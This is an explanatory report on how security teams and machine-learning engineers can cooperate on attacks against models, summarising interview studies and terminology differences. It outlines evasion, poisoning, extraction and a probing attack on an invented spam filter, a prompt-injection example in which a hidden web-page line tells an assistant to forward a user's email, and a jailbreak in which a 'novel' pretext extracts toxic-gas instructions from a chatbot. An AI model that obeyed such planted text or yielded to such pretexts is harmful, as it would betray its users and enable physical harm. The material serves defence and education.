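# Getting security teams and machine-learning engineers to work together on AI risk

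## The two groups and how each handles risk

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone has written. To build a spam filter, for example, engineers collect messages that people have already sorted into junk and ordinary mail, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) until its answers match the sorting. In an organisation that runs such a model, two groups of staff are responsible for it. The security team protects systems and data against attackers. The machine-learning engineers, who here include data scientists and data engineers, build, train and run the models. Attackers may try to trick, corrupt or copy a model, and researchers call the study of these attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning. The security team has to defend the model, but it is mostly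 the engineers who understand it, and interviewers have found since 2020 that the two groups often do not discuss these attacks.

### Two working weeks

Security analysts spend much of the week watching and checking computer systems. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Information Security Analysts* (2026), they monitor networks, investigate breaches, run firewalls and encryption software, look for vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker can use), and write the disaster recovery plan and keep testing it. Some are on call at night. Many organisations do their monitoring from a security operations centre. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), junior analysts there review alerts from monitoring software, dismiss the false alarms and pass the rest to more experienced colleagues.

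Security analysts now use language models as tools. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a field study in which 45 analysts at one organisation put 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. They most often asked what a command meant (31% of queries), and another 22% of queries were requests for help with writing. Using a model this way probably teaches an analyst little about how it fails under attack.

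Most security analysts have a degree in computing or a related field, and many have worked in an IT department, often as network administrators. Employers like professional certificates. Good work is hard to measure because the best result is an incident that never happens, so analysts report what they can count, such as attempted attacks and breaches.

Machine-learning engineers work toward a measurable target. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, sorts their work into four tasks: collecting and labelling data, experimenting with models, evaluating and deploying them, and monitoring them once deployed. To evaluate a model, an engineer computes a metric such as accuracy on a held-out test set, which contains labelled examples not used in training, and checks whether the model performs better than the one already running. The follow-up study, *We Have No Idea How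 Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), describes this as a loop in which engineers periodically retrain the model, release each new version to a growing fraction of users, and monitor it for problems the test set missed.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Scientists* (2025) recommends linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics as school subjects, and notes that some employers want a master's degree or a doctorate. The listed duties include testing models for accuracy but nothing about attackers. The Bureau also lists similar occupations for each job, and data scientists and security analysts do not appear on each other's lists. The list for data scientists includes actuaries and economists, while the one for security analysts includes network administrators and support specialists. Only software developers and computer research scientists are on both.

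Few people have experience in both security and machine learning. ISC2, a professional body for security staff, made this point when it reported an October 2023 talk by someone who does, Thomas Scanlon of Carnegie Mellon University. Scanlon told the audience that the gap between the fields has to close "from both sides".

### Starting from an attacker, starting from data

Security teams start by asking who might attack a system, what the attacker wants and what they can reach. They traditionally classify the possible damage as a loss of confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and behaviour stay as the owner intended) or availability (the system works when people need it). *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that all three still apply to AI, but with different things at risk. An attacker may now want the model's weights or training data,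 or may want to stop the training run.

Security staff have built a routine around these questions. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows the institute's usual six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes the routine in more practical detail. A newly found vulnerability gets a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue and a severity score out of ten. The vendor issues a patch, often on "Patch Tuesday", and customers install it. If an attacker gets in first, responders work out how far the damage reaches, cut off the affected machines and look for the cause.

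Machine-learning engineers begin with data and ask how often the model will be wrong on more data of the same kind. Error on a held-out test set is a good estimate of this if future inputs come from the same source as the test examples. When real-world inputs change and the error rises, engineers retrain the model on newer data. They also have a kind of patch. The engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* wrap hand-written rules around a model to catch known failures, and add failures from real use to the evaluation set.

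Retraining a model when its data change resembles incident response, but the two jobs differ because attackers, unlike ordinary data, react to a fix. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how spammers in 2005 evaded filters that read text by moving their message into attached images. Defenders ran text recognition on the images, and spammers then added noise so that the software could not read them. A team that retrains after each of these moves is always responding to the previous attack.

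An invented spam filter illustrates the difference. It adds up a weight for each word and blocks any message with a total above zero. "Winner" counts +3, "prize" +2 and "free" +1, while "agenda", "minutes", "attached" and "regards", all common in office mail, count −2 each. Engineers test the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. It lets 50 spam messages through and blocks 50 legitimate ones, so its accuracy is 99%. A spammer then takes the message "winner, prize, free", which totals +6, and adds the four office words. The total falls to 6 − 8 = −2, and the message gets through. If no spam in the test set scores above 6, adding the same four words gets all 5,000 spam messages past the filter, and accuracy over the whole set drops to 49.5%.

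The 99% was a correct answer to a question about senders who are not trying to beat the filter. In symbols, for a model *f* and *n* test examples *x* with true labels *y*, the engineers measured

$$\text{average error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(x_i)\neq y_i]$$

and the spammer's trick calls for

$$\text{error under attack}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'\in\Phi(x_i)}\mathbf 1[f(x')\neq y_i]$$

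where Φ(*x*) is the set of versions of *x* that the attacker is able to produce. If spammers can add words and honest senders change nothing, the first figure is 1% and the second 50.5%.

In practice, a spammer needs only a rough idea of the filter's weights. Biggio and Roli describe spammers who guessed "good words" at random from a vocabulary, and more careful attackers who train a substitute model on similar data and build an attack against it, which usually works on the real model too.

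Testing against an attacker can give misleading results if the attacker is weak. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files and got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinear mathematics, but their attack was suited to linear models. Biggio and colleagues built an attack that follows the gradient, the direction in which a change to the input moves the model's output fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too. Biggio and Roli therefore want accuracy plotted against how much the attacker may change the input, instead of reported as a single score, because the model that is most accurate without an attack can be much less accurate than others under a strong one.

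### Four kinds of attack

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of attacks, but four names are enough for most conversations between the two groups.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input so that the model gives the wrong output | An altered stop sign reads as a speed-limit sign to a car's vision system |
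| Poisoning | Tampers with training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants | Users bombard Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learns from its conversations, with abuse until it talks the same way (2016) |
| Extraction | Queries a model to copy it or to recover its training data | A competitor sends a paid model thousands of questions and trains a copy on the answers |
| Prompt injection | Places text in a language model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions | A web page hides a line that tells an AI assistant to forward its user's email |

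Extraction is the easiest of these to overlook. Vassilev and colleagues devote a whole branch of their list to the theft of training data and models. Scanlon told the ISC2 audience that stealing data is not an objective of attacks on machine learning, but this is too strong. Even Scanlon's own examples included an attacker who infers what data a model learned from. Such an attacker may need only an ordinary customer's access. Each query can look legitimate, so an analyst watching for intruders may see nothing odd.

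### Why a model puts both groups in the same problem

In conventional software, behaviour comes from code, which security teams protect by restricting who may change it and reviewing the changes. Much of a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so anyone who can change the data can change the behaviour without changing any code. Many models train on public data, as Scanlon pointed out, which gives outsiders a way to do this. Outsiders can also change a language model's behaviour while it is running, because instructions and the material to work on arrive together as text, and a sentence in a document can act as a command. The engineers can identify where the data come from, and the security team knows how to investigate who else could have written them.

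An attack can also enter at one stage and take effect at another. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds training examples that pair a small mark, such as a sticker on a stop sign, with a wrong label. The finished model handles ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its test, because the held-out set contains no stickers. Much later, the attacker puts a sticker on a real sign and the model misreads it. Biggio and Roli describe a version in which the attacker publishes the corrupted model for others to download and build on, so the victim's own training data are clean. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with common software vulnerabilities, which tend to come from an isolated mistake such as a badly set access control. An incident responder may have to trace the model's wrong output back through a data pipeline that belongs to another department.

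The third difficulty is that many model weaknesses have no patch. When users corrupted Tay, Microsoft suspended it. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that suspension may not work for a model already on customers' devices, and that nobody had a clear way to check that a repaired model performs as well as the old one and no longer has the weakness. Researchers have studied evasion of image classifiers, the longest-running case, for over a decade, and Sinha and colleagues judge that the field has made little progress.

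In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) proved that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters meant to keep a language model from producing forbidden output, withstands every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what any finite set of axioms can prove. It shows that a prompt that gets through always exists, but not how to find one, so defenders can still make the search harder. When NIST announced the proof's journal publication in June 2026, it said this would require red teams (people who test a system by acting as its attackers) that keep looking for new prompts, guardrail updates as they find them, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly.

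Security staff have dealt with unpatchable weaknesses before. Sinha and colleagues give two examples. Spectre is a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which routes traffic across the internet, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. The industry blocks known exploits, adds safeguards that make attacks harder, and puts several layers of defence around the weak part. A security team can apply that experience to a model, but it will usually need the engineers to change the guardrails, retrain the model, and explain how much each change reduces accuracy. Attackers will also look for the weakest part of the whole system, whichever department owns it. Most AI systems are models inside many layers of ordinary software, so stealing a password may be easier than devising a clever prompt.

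### From spam filters to company programmes

Biggio and Roli date academic work on attacks on machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past linear filters. Researchers went on to demonstrate poisoning attacks, in 2006 against software that generates signatures for computer worms and in 2008 against spam filters.

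Two groups of researchers then found the same gradient-based evasion while working on different problems. Biggio's group was trying to defeat malware and spam detectors. Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2014, were trying to see what image networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but found changes that people could hardly see. These different aims affected how each side tests. The smallest change that fools a model measures how sensitive the model is, whereas a security assessment has to show what happens under the strongest attack the situation allows. Biggio and Roli complain that newcomers after 2014 rediscovered much that security researchers already knew.

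Companies became involved later. Siva Kumar and colleagues list initiatives at Google, Microsoft and IBM, a first report from the market research firm Gartner in February 2019, and an AI red team at Facebook that they call the industry's first. AI Village, a community of hackers and researchers interested in AI security, began meeting in 2018. In October 2019 Tabassi, Burns and colleagues published a first draft list of attacks and terms for NIST, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. In 2020 Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and others released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks in a format that security analysts already used.

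Siva Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and had interviewed staff at 28 organisations, proposed extending the company's Security Development Lifecycle to machine learning. The lifecycle is a set of checks that accompanies software from design to release. Microsoft developed it after the Code Red worm of 2001, when the company stopped new development for two months and paired its security experts with its developers. The paper reports 45% fewer vulnerabilities in Windows Vista than in Windows XP, and 91% fewer in SQL Server 2005 than in the 2000 version. These are one company's before-and-after counts of reported vulnerabilities, and other things changed between versions too, but they are a reason to think that pairing security experts with developers can work.

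The attacks have continued to change since then. NIST (2026) released a new draft of its list on 9 November, focused on agents (systems in which a language model takes actions as well as producing text). It is accepting comments until 18 December.

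## Finding out what each group knows and assumes

Before an organisation can bring its security team and machine-learning engineers together, someone has to find out what each group knows about attacks on models and what it assumes the other is doing. Researchers have asked staff at many companies similar questions since 2020. The answers suggest what to expect, and the researchers' methods require little more than a few hours and a whiteboard.

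### Interviewing both groups

Siva Kumar and colleagues based their 2020 proposals on interviews at 28 organisations. At each one, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. At small organisations, one person might hold both roles, or the two might share a team. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and most worked in fields where security already mattered, such as health care, government and cybersecurity.

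All 28 organisations interviewed said that AI security was important to their business, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was far more worried about phishing and malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

Most organisations also lacked the tools to secure their models. The paper gives the number as 25 of 28 in its introduction and 22 of 25 in its findings, which leave out three government organisations that gave no usable answer. The second figure is probably right, since it also appears in a table, but the share is nearly the same either way (89% or 88%). The paper also reports 29 answers on which attack would hurt an organisation most, although each of the 28 organisations could pick only one. Ten of those answers were poisoning,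 six were model theft and two were evasion.

Many of the security analysts assumed that the algorithms in TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch, free libraries that engineers use to build models, were already secure against these attacks. The people who wrote those libraries never see the training data or the finished model. The assumption was still a sensible guess for someone who knows ordinary software, because a library from Google or Facebook has usually had a lot of security testing. Ten of the organisations used machine learning as a cloud service, and one respondent expected the provider to have handled robustness.

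The engineers had a different worry. One did not expect any system to be immune to spoofing, but wanted to know how it would fail and what the worst outcome could be. Security teams are used to working out worst outcomes, so the two groups could have answered this together.

Siva Kumar and colleagues counted most answers by organisation, so readers can't tell how often the two people at one company contradicted each other. Someone checking their own organisation should record the two sets of answers separately.

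### Asking engineers to draw the system

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to get more than yes-or-no answers. The researchers interviewed 15 people who worked with machine learning at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Each participant described a current project and drew its pipeline (the steps from collecting data to using the model's output) on a shared digital whiteboard. The interviewers first asked where security problems could arise, and only afterwards described evasion, poisoning and membership inference, a form of extraction in which the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Participants then marked on their drawings, in another colour, any attack they thought relevant.

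The two colours separate what people think of unprompted from what they accept once someone suggests it. Five of the 15 interviewees did not mention attacks on models until the interviewers asked.

Many participants mixed up ordinary security and model security. One, reasoning about evasion, said the attacker would need to know which cryptographic keys or access tokens the company used. Another drew an arrow from the word "backdoor" to the project's Python modules, although the interviewers meant backdoor poisoning. A third thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the model, but the interviewers had in mind an attack through data that users upload. In each case the engineer considered who could break in instead of what the model does with a permitted input. Break-ins do happen, but an engineer who thinks every attack is one will naturally conclude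 that the security team should deal with it.

The interviews also turned up defences that participants often didn't recognise as defences. All 13 participants who mentioned any protection named ordinary ones such as passwords or encryption, and eight also mentioned something that makes the model itself harder to attack. One team sent inputs that produced low-confidence outputs back for retraining, purely to improve accuracy. Three had a person checking part of the process for reasons unrelated to security. Because such checks aren't recorded as defences, a manager could later automate one to save money without realising that it protected the model.

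Participants' ratings of their own knowledge were a poor guide to what they knew. One who claimed to know adversarial machine learning well seemed to think that poisoning was a problem only for neural networks. Another said they knew nothing about it, but correctly explained that someone could send a model 100,000 images and use the results to build a copy of it. Two cases among 15 participants prove little, but they are a reason to ask staff to explain an attack instead of asking whether they are familiar with it.

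Engineers described whole workflows, and six described several models or pipelines in one project, whereas academic papers usually cover attacks on a single model in isolation. Bieringer and colleagues add that most academic work has been about evasion, which hardly any of the organisations in the 2020 interviews had picked as their main concern. A security team that prepares for a first meeting by reading papers may therefore focus on the wrong attack and take too narrow a view of the system.

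### How many engineers have heard of the attacks

Two surveys tried to quantify this. The first was *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021). Later accounts give different sample sizes for it because it had several groups of respondents. Between July and October 2020, 94 people completed the main questionnaire, and the researchers removed the students, leaving 83 practitioners. A separate pilot had 41 practitioners and 32 students.

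The questionnaire named four attacks: poisoning, evasion, inversion (recovering training data from a model) and impersonation (getting a model to take the attacker for someone else). Each name came with a short explanation, so that nobody would answer "unfamiliar" just because the label was new. Even so, 24% of the practitioners, about 20 people, had never heard of any of the four.

Of the respondents, 65% rated the security of their models as important or very important, but these ratings had almost no correlation with how much they knew about it (*r* = 0.07). Years of experience with machine learning did correlate with knowledge (*r* = 0.36), while academic degree and company size had no detectable effect. A manager who asks engineers whether they care about security will therefore learn very little about whether they understand it.

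Boenisch and colleagues also concluded that awareness was low overall, but the evidence for this is weaker, and the 24% is the more useful result. They combined answers about attacks and defences into a score, then rescaled it so that the least aware respondent got 0 and the most aware got 1. The median was 0.39. This scale ranks respondents against each other, so it cannot show that the whole group knows little.

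Survey respondents also said who secures their models. Most named somebody, but some at companies of every size answered "nobody". One relied on cloud providers to store data and train models and hoped their default security was enough, much as the security analysts trusted the libraries.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people, mostly engineers and researchers, in at least 26 countries. Of these, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 35% of security and 29% of adversarial machine learning. Only 17% reported all three. Respondents who knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about adversarial attacks, and their organisations had more protective measures, such as documentation and incident response plans. The paper notes that knowledge could cause concern or concern could lead people to learn more, and the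 survey cannot show which.

The free-text answers may be more useful than the percentages. Eleven respondents dismissed evasion because they thought outsiders could not access the data. Five gave reasons about training data, which an evasion attack does not involve. Six others took evasion seriously but did not consider it a security issue, and one suggested it might be overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. An engineer who sees evasion this way will try to improve the model and has no reason to call the security team.

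The engineers may be right not to worry much. Twenty-four of the 139 said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described an attack on a model. Two of those five reported image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The other 19 answers were about data breaches or ordinary attacks such as hijacked computing power, or were too vague to classify. Bieringer and colleagues also suggest that low concern may reflect how rare harmful attacks were, although one of their interviewees, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen plenty of criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit semi-automated fraud.

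One of the five cases involved an attack that neither group would easily catch alone. Workers at a partner company, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling. Engineers might notice the bad labels but would probably blame carelessness. A security team knows about disgruntled insiders but seldom looks at labels.

A count of known attacks also depends on somebody looking for them, and the next study found no one who did.

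### Why engineers do not build defences

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists, data engineers and people in similar jobs. They recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and paid $89 for a 90-minute interview. The advertisement did not mention security, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. The interviewers asked first about each person's background and current project and last about adversarial machine learning, to see whether anyone would bring up security unprompted.

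Nearly half of the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning. Only one had implemented a defence, and only one had tested a model against adversarial attacks before releasing it. Nobody monitored running models for attacks.

The researchers attributed this partly to how engineers learn. No one can keep up with all the new material, so participants learned what a project, a compliance course or a degree required, which rarely included attacks on models. Compliance courses covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had come across attacks on models in university courses, and each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a concrete defence. Several others knew of the subject only from podcasts, blogs or social media. Companies ran lunchtime talks and programming contests for their data scientists, but no participant recalled a security team taking part.

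Some participants did things close to security work. One asked colleagues to give a new model any input they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke it. Another regularly compared current data with data from a month earlier. The first might expose a crude evasion attack and the second might reveal large-scale poisoning, but neither is likely to catch a small, carefully chosen change to one input. A security team could still start from these habits, since extending a test that engineers already run is easier than introducing a new one.

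Several participants had no contact with their company's security staff. Data scientists did not know how colleagues had gathered or protected the data, and a data engineer did not know much about what the models would need to do. Some treated data as safe because it came from inside the company or from a client, without knowing whether anyone had checked it. None of these people could have traced a backdoor poisoning attack from the training data to the running model. Anyone trying to find these gaps in knowledge should talk to the people who collect the data as well as those who train the model.

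When the interviewers asked who was responsible for protecting models, participants gave different answers. One named the security programmer, another the web developers and a third "the security guys or the IT guys". One thought the owner of the company would be responsible for a breach. Another said nobody cared about the issue at the companies where they had worked. Only one participant had a dedicated team for protecting models. A few took responsibility without being told to, including one who removed private information from a dataset because it seemed right.

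Lack of knowledge was not the only obstacle. Participants complained of short deadlines, and one who worked on defence intelligence estimated that adequate protection would take three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate. One participant thought customers would accept the loss of accuracy if the threat could make a project collapse. Another said that a bank would not, and that security staff should adapt instead of the modellers. None of the 21 participants knew of any tool for defending models. Mink and colleagues recommend building such tools into the libraries that engineers already use, naming someone responsible for each model's security, and supporting security champions, who are engineers who promote security within their own team.

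### Two mistakes about who can attack a model

Two participants in this study each made a mistake that leads to a reasonable-sounding decision to do nothing.

One contracting company let customers query its models through an interface, and an attacker can often work out an evasion from the answers alone. But a data engineer there believed that evasion required deep access to the company's back end, the servers and databases that customers do not see. The engineer considered evasion a minor concern because anyone with that access could do worse things.

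The invented spam filter from the previous section shows how. Suppose a spammer opens an ordinary account with the mail provider and sends test messages to it. The spammer can see only which messages arrive.

1. The message "free" scores +1. The filter blocks everything above zero, so it does not arrive.
2. The spammer sends "free" again with one extra word. The filter gives "holiday" no weight, so "free holiday" still scores +1 and does not arrive.
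3. "Free agenda" scores 1 − 2 = −1, and arrives. The spammer now knows that "agenda" has a weight of −1 or lower.
4. After 500 such messages the spammer has sorted 500 words and can pick out the four office words that get the spam through.

The spammer never accessed the back end. The provider might have noticed 500 nearly identical messages, but only if the security team was recording them and an engineer had explained what such a pattern means.

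The other mistake came from a data scientist and manager in banking, whose company let clients query models trained on sensitive financial data and see the outputs. The manager worried most about data breaches and thought the company was protected because any attacker would face the security team first. That is true of an intruder who steals a password, but a client with a valid account has already passed the security team's checks and can attack the model through ordinary queries.

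Such a client might enter one person's details into a credit model and get an answer with 99% confidence, when people with similar details get about 80%. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so this is some evidence that the person was in the training data. The client can repeat this for a list of people. The security team can limit how many queries each client makes, but the engineers have to change the model to reduce what each answer reveals. For example, they can use differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the model. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

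The same manager described the security team as "relatively isolated" and said the two groups had never worked on a project together. So the manager was relying on the security team for protection, though its members may not have known what the models could reveal.

These mistakes are easy to make. Towards the end of each interview, Mink and colleagues defined adversarial machine learning and gave several examples, and some participants made the same mistakes while listening. Only a detailed discussion cleared them up. A short presentation to both groups may therefore leave people familiar with the terms but still wrong about who can carry out an attack.

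### Gaps in the evidence, and newer studies

All of these samples are small and self-selected. Of the 1,471 people who opened the link to Boenisch and colleagues' survey, 94 finished it. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly from an online community for users of a toolbox for attacking and defending models, whose members surely know more than the average engineer. The freelancers Mink and colleagues interviewed may have less contact with security teams than permanent staff.

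Interviews help researchers discover which mistakes people make, but they give poor estimates of how common those mistakes are. None of the 21 participants monitored for attacks, but even if 13% of all engineers did, a random sample of 21 would include none of them about one time in twenty (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). The freelancers were also not a random sample, and Mink and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

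The evidence is also old, and most of it comes from engineers. Only the 2020 interviews included security staff as a group. All the papers except Mink's came out before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Mink's participants worked mainly on forecasts, recommendations and classification. Prompt injection appears in none of the five studies, though it is now among the first attacks a security team is likely to hear about.

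McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations already relied on AI. Six worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, three in data analytics, and the other six in areas such as marketing, product design and customer support. None was a machine-learning engineer, and the interviews covered AI governance in general rather than attacks. Ten of the 15 described departments that worked in isolation and communicated poorly, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility.

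The paper's list of who raised each point shows that all six people in non-technical jobs wanted clearer responsibility, compared with two of the three data analysts and two of the six people in IT and security. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance. But people who have to ask around for an answer may also notice sooner than technical staff when nobody is responsible for something, so a product manager or a customer support lead is worth including in a diagnosis.

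*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 people from security operations centres at 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants, who included analysts, security engineers, red teamers and managers, discussed using language models as tools for security work. Most valued the models for repetitive jobs such as writing reports, and a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks. Many worried that colleagues would rely on a model too much and miss a real attack.

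The researchers had prepared a list of five risks to discuss, including invented answers and leaks of sensitive data. They left out prompt injection and poisoning because they wanted to talk about consequences rather than methods of attack. Participants kept bringing up these attacks anyway. This suggests that at least some security staff now think about attacks on language models without being asked, unlike the analyst who called such attacks futuristic in 2020. But Thurner and colleagues accepted only people with hands-on experience of language models, and turned away three applicants who had none. Participants were also thinking about tools they used themselves, and an analyst who worries about prompt injection in a security assistant may still know nothing about the credit model that another department is running.

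| Study | Security staff | Machine-learning engineers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020) | One at each of 28 organisations | One at each of the same 28, sometimes the same person | None |
| Boenisch and colleagues (2021) | None as a group | 83 | None |
| Bieringer and colleagues (2022) | None as a group | 15, including managers | None |
| Grosse and colleagues (2022) | None as a group | Most of 139 | Some auditors, product owners and others |
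| Mink and colleagues (2023) | None | 21 | None |
| McCormack and colleagues (2025) | 6, including IT infrastructure | None, but 3 data analysts | 6 |
| Thurner and colleagues (2026) | 25 | None | None |

Neither of the newer studies used the same questions with both groups at one organisation. Someone inside an organisation can do that in an afternoon or two.

### Questions to put to both groups

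It is best to interview the groups separately, with identically worded questions, and to name attacks only at the end. The drawing should come first, as it did in Bieringer and colleagues' study, because the later questions refer to it.

1. **Can you draw how data gets into this model and where its answers go?** Ask people to mark the parts they are unsure about. If neither group can fill in a part, find out who can.
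2. **Where could an attacker interfere, and what access would they need?** An answer that mentions only passwords, keys and servers probably comes from someone who thinks of every attack as a break-in.
3. **What could a paying customer with an ordinary account make the model do, or learn from it?** This tests for both of the mistakes that Mink and colleagues found.
4. **What on this drawing would make an attack harder, and why is it there?** Engineers may point to a manual check or a retraining step that the security team has never heard of.
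5. **If someone had attacked the model last month, what would have shown it, and who would have looked?** Ask to see the log or the alert.
6. **What do you expect the library or the cloud provider to protect against, and where do they promise that?** Many people will have assumed it without checking.
7. **Who is responsible for securing this model?** Ask for a person's name, then go and ask that person whether they agree.
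8. **How much accuracy or time would you give up for a defence, and who would decide?** The bank's modeller and the bank's security staff might have given very different answers.
9. **When did you last work on something with the other group?** If the answer is never, treat any claim that the other group has the problem covered as a guess.

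## Settling words the two groups use differently

Interviews like those in the previous section only work if both groups understand the questions the same way. The engineer who connected "backdoor" to a project's Python modules gave a reasonable answer about a different kind of backdoor. Eight other words, all ordinary, cause similar trouble.

### What each group usually means

| Word | Security team | Machine-learning engineers | A sentence that goes wrong |
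|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | How likely an attack is and how much damage it would do | The model's average error | An engineer says "the new model has lower risk", and the security team thinks an attack has become less likely |
| Threat | Someone or something that could compromise a system | Anything that could spoil the model's results | An engineer says "the main threat is seasonal change", and an analyst asks who is behind it |
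| Attack | A real attempt to break into or misuse a system | Any method of making a model fail, including the team's own tests | An engineer reports that "the attack succeeded on 19% of prompts", and the security team opens an incident |
| Robustness | Holding up against a capable attacker | Staying accurate when the data change | An engineer says "the model is robust", and an analyst crosses evasion off the list |
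| Integrity | Nobody has changed the system or its data without permission | The data are complete and consistent | An analyst says "we checked the model's integrity", and engineers think someone tested its answers |
| Bias | Unfair treatment, as in everyday speech | Also a consistent error in one direction | An engineer says "we accepted more bias to get less variance", and the security team hears an admission of discrimination |
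| Safety | Preventing injury and accidents, or loosely the same as security | The model does not produce harmful output | An engineer says "the model is safe", and an analyst lets it read customer records |
| Security | Protection of the whole system, model included, against attackers | Passwords, servers and networks | An analyst asks "is the model secure?", and an engineer says yes because the server has a password |

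These are typical uses, and plenty of people in either group use a word the other way. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a large survey of how different communities use such terms. Until someone runs one, most of the evidence comes from how people use the words in papers.

The difference between the two meanings of "risk" is the easiest to miss, because both involve probability. Machine-learning textbooks call the invented spam filter's 1% average error its empirical risk. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers take a similar approach when they train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. They collect examples of forbidden requests and lower the model's average likelihood of answering them. As with the spam filter, a low average is weak evidence of how the model will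 handle an attacker, who looks for a request that is not among the examples.

The two kinds of robustness can conflict. Qi and colleagues cite research in which making a model more robust to attacks made it less robust to natural changes in its data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires both "robustness" and "cybersecurity". *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists protection against adversarial and poisoning attacks as a cybersecurity duty, so an engineer looking only under "robustness" could miss it. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) suggests asking "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". For example, "the filter's accuracy is robust to seasonal changes in mail" answers both questions and makes clear that the claim is not about spammers.

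Security staff themselves use "integrity" in two ways. Data integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authorisation. An analyst can check a model file's data integrity by comparing the file with an approved copy. System integrity means that the system does its job free from unauthorised manipulation. An evasion attack violates system integrity without changing any files, and a model trained on poisoned data will still match its approved copy. Other specialists use the word differently. Microsoft puts deliberately misleading AI output under "information integrity", and safety engineers use "safety integrity level" for how reliably a protective function works when needed.

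Safety engineering offers "hazard" as a useful term alongside "threat". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, and a threat as an event that can affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Seasonal change is then a hazard, and calling it one doesn't imply that someone caused it. But sources also differ on what "hazard" means. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the harmful outcome itself, and "attack" for the method of bringing it about.

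### Is a dangerous answer a safety failure or a security failure?

Chinese and Russian each use a single word for safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). English has two, but people disagree about what each one covers. The UK government founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise national security and crime.

Suppose a hardware shop runs a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products. A user asks again, saying it is for a scene in a novel, and gets accurate instructions. Researchers call a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards a jailbreak. Three attempts to separate safety from security lead to three different answers about whose problem this is.

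Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety means preventing the system from harming the outside world, and security means protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Getting past the chatbot's guardrail is a security failure because the guardrail is part of the system. If someone makes the gas, that is a safety failure as well. Critics of jailbreak research object that such instructions are often crude or impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the broken guardrail matters anyway, because more capable models will be able to reveal more dangerous things. On this view, the shop needs the security team to investigate how the guardrail failed and the engineers to judge the answer and change the model. This is sensible, but it does not settle which team should start.

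The distinction may also matter to the shop's lawyers. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company with no guardrails could be liable for the harm, while one that followed best practice might not be if a user deliberately bypassed its guardrails. They add that the law here is unsettled.

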